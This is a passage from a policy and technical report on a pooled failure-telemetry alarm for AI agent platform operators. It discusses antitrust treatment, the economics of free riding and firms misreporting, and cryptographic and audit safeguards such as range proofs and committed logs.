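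Guidance could deal with telemetry pools in a page or two. For example, the agencies could announce that they would not normally challenge a pool that publishes only an alarm, keeps it away from pricing systems and lets each member decide alone how to respond. But they could withdraw that promise as easily as they withdrew their earlier guidance. Schnabel and Crane also favour guidance, but only as a first step.

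Others oppose any exemption. They argue that courts applying the rule of reason can already distinguish a narrow safety project from a cartel, so an exemption would mainly help companies whose plans could not pass that test. In their view, a company that considers a model too dangerous to release can hold it back on its own, and if all companies need to slow down, the government can require it. One of the Chamber's experts argued for such regulation because, in the expert's view, the leading developers have shown they lack the right incentives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". Another of the Chamber's experts admitted that if the law stays as it is, fear of lawsuits may discourage cooperation that would benefit consumers.

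For a telemetry pool, guidance or a favourable review letter would probably be enough. An alarm carries little risk under ordinary law, and S. 5105 would protect only a pool with a narrow purpose, and only after its members had proved that purpose in court. A statute would help more with exchanges that can't wait for a review, such as details of suspicious accounts, and with joint delays, which courts are likely to regard as limits on output. If Congress keeps the provisions on information sharing and joint delays in one bill, the operators might be worse off, because opponents of joint delays could block both.

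## Whether operators would take part and report truthfully

Even a lawful pool with flawless cryptography will fail if operators don't join or if they report false data. Each operator decides based on its own gains and risks, so its choice may not be the best one for all five together.

### Free riding

If the pool publishes an alarm, every operator receives it, including any that contributed nothing. Each would therefore prefer to let the others bear the costs and the risk of disclosure, which economists call free riding.

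Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that spend money on security and can share what they learn. Suppose each would spend $100,000 a year on its own. In the simplest version of the model, if each shares half of what it learns, both can spend about $67,000 and be as secure as before. If A stops sharing while B continues, B has to spend the full $100,000. A benefits from half of that spending, so it needs to spend only $50,000 itself. B no longer gains anything by sharing, and if it stops too, both have to spend $100,000 again. Gordon and colleagues conclude that firms left to themselves share nothing, although both would be better off sharing.

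The comparison with telemetry is loose, because an operator already counts its failed calls for its own use. But it can still withhold those counts from the pool while receiving the alarm. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified an ISAC. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* adds that a firm may hide an attack because it fears that disclosure would hurt its sales or share price.

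Rivals may be even less willing to share information about demand, which failure totals partly reveal. *Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Gal-Or, 1985) models firms that each have private information about demand and decide how much to reveal before choosing their output. The only equilibrium (an outcome where no firm gains by changing its own choice) was to share nothing. *Trade associations as information exchange mechanisms* (Kirby, 1988) found that sharing can be an equilibrium if firms receive information only in return for their own and their costs rise steeply enough with output. Operators short of computing capacity might meet the cost condition.

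### When rivals share willingly

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) reached a more hopeful result in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* by including customers' reactions. In their model, two firms choose how much to invest in security and how much security information to share, then set their prices. Sharing is risky because details of a breach may leak. In 2003, for instance, a security company cut ties with CERT, a government-sponsored reporting centre, after accusing it of passing reported flaws to third parties. But sharing can also make customers trust both firms more, which increases demand.

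Under these assumptions, when one firm shares more, the other does too. Large firms share more than small ones, and firms with similar products share more than firms with different ones. But if one firm's sharing reduces demand for the other's product, neither shares anything. A telemetry pool could raise or reduce demand for the other operators' products. Customers might trust agents more if they knew the operators were watching for common faults, or frequent alarms might put them off all five platforms.

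Firms are partly willing to share because sharing weakens price competition. When A shares information, B's product becomes more attractive and B raises its price, which lets A raise its own. Firms with similar products compete harder on price, so they gain more from weakening that competition. A competition authority would not regard weaker price competition as a benefit of the pool.

### Limiting access to contributors

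The pool could also give its results only to operators that contribute. Suppose contributing costs A and B $20,000 a month each in staff time and risk, and each would gain $30,000 a month from the other's data. The table shows their monthly gains or losses in thousands of dollars, with A's first.

| Who contributes | Results open to everyone | Results for contributors only |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
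| Only A | −20, 30 | −20, 0 |
| Only B | 30, −20 | 0, −20 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

With open results, A does better by staying out whatever B does. With restricted results, A does better by contributing if B does too, but loses $20,000 if it contributes alone. If each operator expects the other to stay out, both will therefore stay out.

The software can reduce the risk of going first. SEPIA can delay a computation until a minimum number of participants are online. Burkhart and colleagues included this setting so that participants could require a group large enough to protect their privacy, but it would also prevent any operator from contributing to an empty pool. An early public commitment by a large operator might help as well. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, firms share more when they join one after another, though the authors attribute this to tacit collusion.

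Restricting the results to contributors makes a pool harder to defend under competition law, because customers can't see its warnings. The operators could publish the warnings and reserve extra detail, such as how many platforms have a problem, for contributors. Operators would then have less reason to join, since the warnings are the most valuable part.

### Does secrecy remove the motive to lie?

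Abbe and colleagues argue that banks have little reason to misreport under their secure-sum protocol. A bank's figure stays private, so a false one brings "no discernible benefits" and could damage the bank's reputation. They acknowledge that the protocol can't guarantee truthful figures and that regulators would still need random inspections and penalties.

Goltsman and Pavlov (2014), in *Communication in Cournot oligopoly*, give the argument some support. In their example, two firms each have secret production costs, either high or low. If they announce their costs to each other, a high-cost firm will claim to have low costs, because a rival that expects strong competition produces less. Suppose instead that both report privately to a neutral mediator, who makes an announcement only if both report high costs. A high-cost firm that lies can still make its rival produce less, but the mediator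 then stays silent whatever the rival reports, so the liar has to choose its output without knowing what the rival will do. If each firm can produce at most 0.9 units, a high-cost firm earns more by reporting honestly when the chance that its rival has low costs is at least 63%.

A published total doesn't penalise lying in this way. If operator C enters 120 failed calls instead of 150, an average total of 1,000 becomes 970. C can add the missing 30 back, so the lie misleads only the other operators. An alarm is more like the mediator, because C can't recover a warning it has suppressed. If C understates its deviation by 30, an alarm set at 60 failures above average goes off only when the true total is more than 90 above average. Operators that depend on the warning therefore have more reason to report truthfully if the pool publishes only an alarm.

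An operator may still have other motives to lie, such as hiding its own instability. If an alarm goes off while B, C, D and E know that their own platforms are healthy, they will suspect A, even though they can't see its count. A can avoid this by reporting a normal 400.

An operator may also want to cause a false alarm. If B adds 100 made-up failures, the alarm goes off in about 98% of normal minutes. Customers may then postpone work on all five platforms, but B might lose less than its rivals. A firm with an automated trading system could profit from being the only one to know that the alarm is false.

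A warning can create legal problems for the operators that receive it. If the alarm goes off at 14:05 and A's agents damage a customer's system at 14:20, the customer will ask why A kept the agents running, and a regulator may too. Operators might therefore report slightly fewer failures than they measure so that the alarm goes off less often.

The secrecy of secure aggregation weakens the motive to lie, but it also makes lies harder to detect, and an operator that lies risks its reputation only if others find out. In an open exchange, the others could compare C's 120 with its usual 150. With masks, they see only a total of 970. Totals at least that low occur by chance in about one minute in 15, so the others can't tell whether anyone lied, let alone who.

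### Range proofs

If E enters 5,000 instead of 50, an average total becomes 5,950. Everyone can see that something is wrong, but the masks hide whose entry caused it.

Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh (2017), in *Prio*, developed a fast way for servers to reject impossible entries without reading them. Suppose the pool accepts counts from 0 to 1,023:

1. E writes its count as ten binary digits. For 50, they are 0000110010, because 50 is 32 + 16 + 2. E splits the count and each digit into random shares and sends one share of each to every server.
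2. The servers check that the digits represent the count, which takes only addition and multiplication by known numbers. They also have to check that each digit *d* is 0 or 1, which is true only if *d* × (*d* − 1) = 0.
3. To save the servers ten secret multiplications, E also sends shares of a curve that encodes all the results. The servers test the curve at a random point, where a false one almost always fails.

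Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh tested the method on a survey with 434 true-or-false questions. Each participant's device needed 26 milliseconds of computing, and five servers around the world processed each submission in under 2 milliseconds on average. The check is reliable only if every server follows the protocol.

A range proof shows that a number is within the allowed range, but not that it is true, as Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh acknowledge. A telemetry pool can't solve this by narrowing the range, because a real retry storm might multiply E's failures by 20, to 1,000. The range has to allow that number, so E can also report 1,000 on a day with few failures.

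Recent designs make input checks more efficient or extend them:

- In *TAPAS* (2026), which uses two servers, each participant proves that it encrypted its input correctly and that the input is within bounds.
- *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) adds proofs that both members of each pair used the same mask. If B adds 9,310 and C subtracts only 9,300, the total is 10 too high. Checking whether all the masks cancel shows only that somebody deviated, while the pairwise proofs can identify who did.
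- In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), participants publish *commitments*, which fix their inputs without revealing them. The paper suggests that they sign these commitments, so that others can check who submitted what.
- *SecDVA* (2026) combines committed inputs with authentication codes on secret shares, which let honest parties detect cheating and stop before any secret comes out.

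None of these designs can verify whether C had 150 failures or 120. Adding checks can also complicate the privacy guarantee. *Armadillo* notes that two earlier systems with input validation lack a formal proof of their claimed privacy against a malicious server.

### Limiting the effect of a false number

The pool could limit how far one liar can move the result by publishing a median. Each operator would divide its deviation by its own standard deviation, and the pool would publish the median of the five values. Even if two operators lie, the median stays within the range of the three honest values. Finding it requires comparing secret values, which takes more computation than adding them but is practical for five numbers.

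This protection makes the warning slightly weaker. A fault that gives every operator 12 extra failures raises the total by three standard deviations, but the median by only 2.5. The median also barely moves in response to an extreme value, such as 300 extra failures reported by A, whether the failures are real or invented.

### Logs that an operator can't rewrite

An auditor could check C's 150 against C's own log, but C might edit the log first. *Towards Verifiable Network Telemetry without Special Purpose Hardware* (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect such changes. Each router regularly publishes a hash of its log. The network company can later produce a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows, without revealing the log, that the company calculated a reported figure correctly from the original version.

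These proofs are still slow to produce, but An and colleagues suggest generating them later on separate machines. Operators could then publish a hash every minute and prove selected counts afterwards. The system assumes that routers record traffic faithfully. If C's software never logs 30 of its failures, the hash and the proof will still be valid, but the count will be 30 too low.

*Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) adds signatures and sequence numbers and links each batch of records to the one before, so that a missing batch shows up as a gap. In tests, the system detected all 500 attempts to tamper with stored records. The paper does not claim to cover hacked machines, stolen signing keys, or events that an application omits before logging. *Verifiable Telemetry Ledgers* (El Khatabi, 2026) proposes a related method. It is an individual internet draft, last revised in September,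 and no standards group has adopted it.

Commitments are still useful because, if C wants to lie, it has to falsify its log before it knows what the total will be or which minutes an auditor will choose. If C altered its reports but not its logs in one minute out of ten, an auditor who checked 30 random minutes would have a 96% chance of catching it. If it altered one minute out of a hundred, the chance would be 26%. The auditor should therefore also check the minutes around alarms and known outages, when operators have the strongest motives to lie.

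### Comparing both ends of a call

An auditor needs someone else's records to catch failures that an operator never logged. When one of operator A's agents calls an outside tool, both A and the tool's provider can log the result. If A reports 370 failures for a set of calls and the providers report 400, the auditor can check those calls for the discrepancy. The parties could sign a receipt for each call, or they could compare only their totals, using secret shares to keep the totals private.

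The two companies' records can differ even when both report truthfully. If A's agent gives up after nine seconds and the tool answers after ten, A records a failure and the provider records a success. A request that gets lost on the way appears only in A's log. Matching records can still be false, because the companies may collude or use the same faulty software. If an agent fails entirely within A's platform, there is no second record.

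For five companies under contract, committed logs with random audits seem to be the best main safeguard, with cross-checks added for widely used tools. Range proofs add little overhead and catch gross errors, but most motives to lie would lead a company to report plausible numbers, which range proofs would miss.

### Honest numbers that don't fit together

Careless definitions can distort the pooled total as much as false reports. Suppose B updates its software to count every retry as a separate failure, and its count rises from 300 to 360. The total rises by 60, the same increase as if a common fault had caused 12 extra failures at each of the five operators.

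He and Yu's system identifies every record format by a hash of its definition, including the units, so a changed definition can't go unnoticed. But two operators can use the same format and still wait different lengths of time before counting a request as failed. The pool could test for this by giving all five operators the same recorded calls and comparing their failure counts.

Operators also have to label times the same way. Suppose A labels each minute by its end and the others label it by its start, which puts A's figures one minute out of step. If any two operators' counts have a correlation of 0.5 within the same minute and none between minutes, the pooled variance should be 1,200 and the lag-1 autocorrelation 0. The mismatch lowers the variance to 880 and raises the autocorrelation to 0.18. If A introduced the new labels during a software update, the rise in autocorrelation could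 look like the start of critical slowing down. He and Yu require each system to declare how inaccurate its clocks may be and which activity it can't observe.

Sampling can do even more harm. To save storage, A might log one call in ten at random and multiply the number of failures by ten. The average would still be 400, but sampling would add 3,600 to the variance of A's count, raising the variance of the total from 400 to 4,000. An extra 60 failures would then be less than one standard deviation. An autocorrelation of 0.5 would fall to 0.05, because random sampling errors hide it just as privacy noise does. Operators should therefore count all failures before they discard any records.

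### Voluntary or compulsory reporting

Abbe and colleagues expected banks to join a pool voluntarily because the burden on them would be so small. They pointed to Markit, a consortium formed in 2001 by dealers in credit default swaps (a kind of insurance against default). The dealers pooled confidential prices and made the anonymised data available to one another and the public. But the dealers could use those prices in their daily business, whereas the benefit of a warning about rare failures is harder to see in advance.

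A legal duty to report would solve the problem of who joins first and keep the membership fixed, which helps to protect individual counts. In Gordon and colleagues' model, enforced sharing always lowers firms' combined costs but doesn't always make them more secure, because they may rely on one another and spend less on their own protection. In one example, a firm's chance of a breach rises from about 0.185% to 0.194%. Operators that neglected their own monitoring would take a similar risk, since a fault on a single platform can go unnoticed in a pooled total.

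A law requiring operators to report can't ensure that they report truthfully, and it may give them more reason to understate their numbers if regulators can use the reports against them. The US airlines' voluntary pool attracted nearly the whole industry with a promise not to punish contributors. A law could include the same promise, but it would still need to provide for audits.

Another option, proposed by Gordon and colleagues, is to charge each firm for the other firms' actual losses and pay it a fixed subsidy equal to the losses expected if everyone cooperated fully. Suppose that, with full cooperation, operator B would have a 2% chance each month of an outage that costs it $1 million. Operator A would receive $20,000 a month and pay $1 million whenever B had one, so A would gain by sharing information that made B's outages less likely. The organisers would have to verify every loss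 and know the probabilities in advance, which is unrealistic while operators have so few recorded failures.

A more practical arrangement would be voluntary to join but binding on members. The contract could require committed logs, independent audits and several months' notice before leaving, and set penalties for false reports. If A refused to join, the remaining pool would cover only 60% of the failures, and the case for a legal duty would be much stronger.
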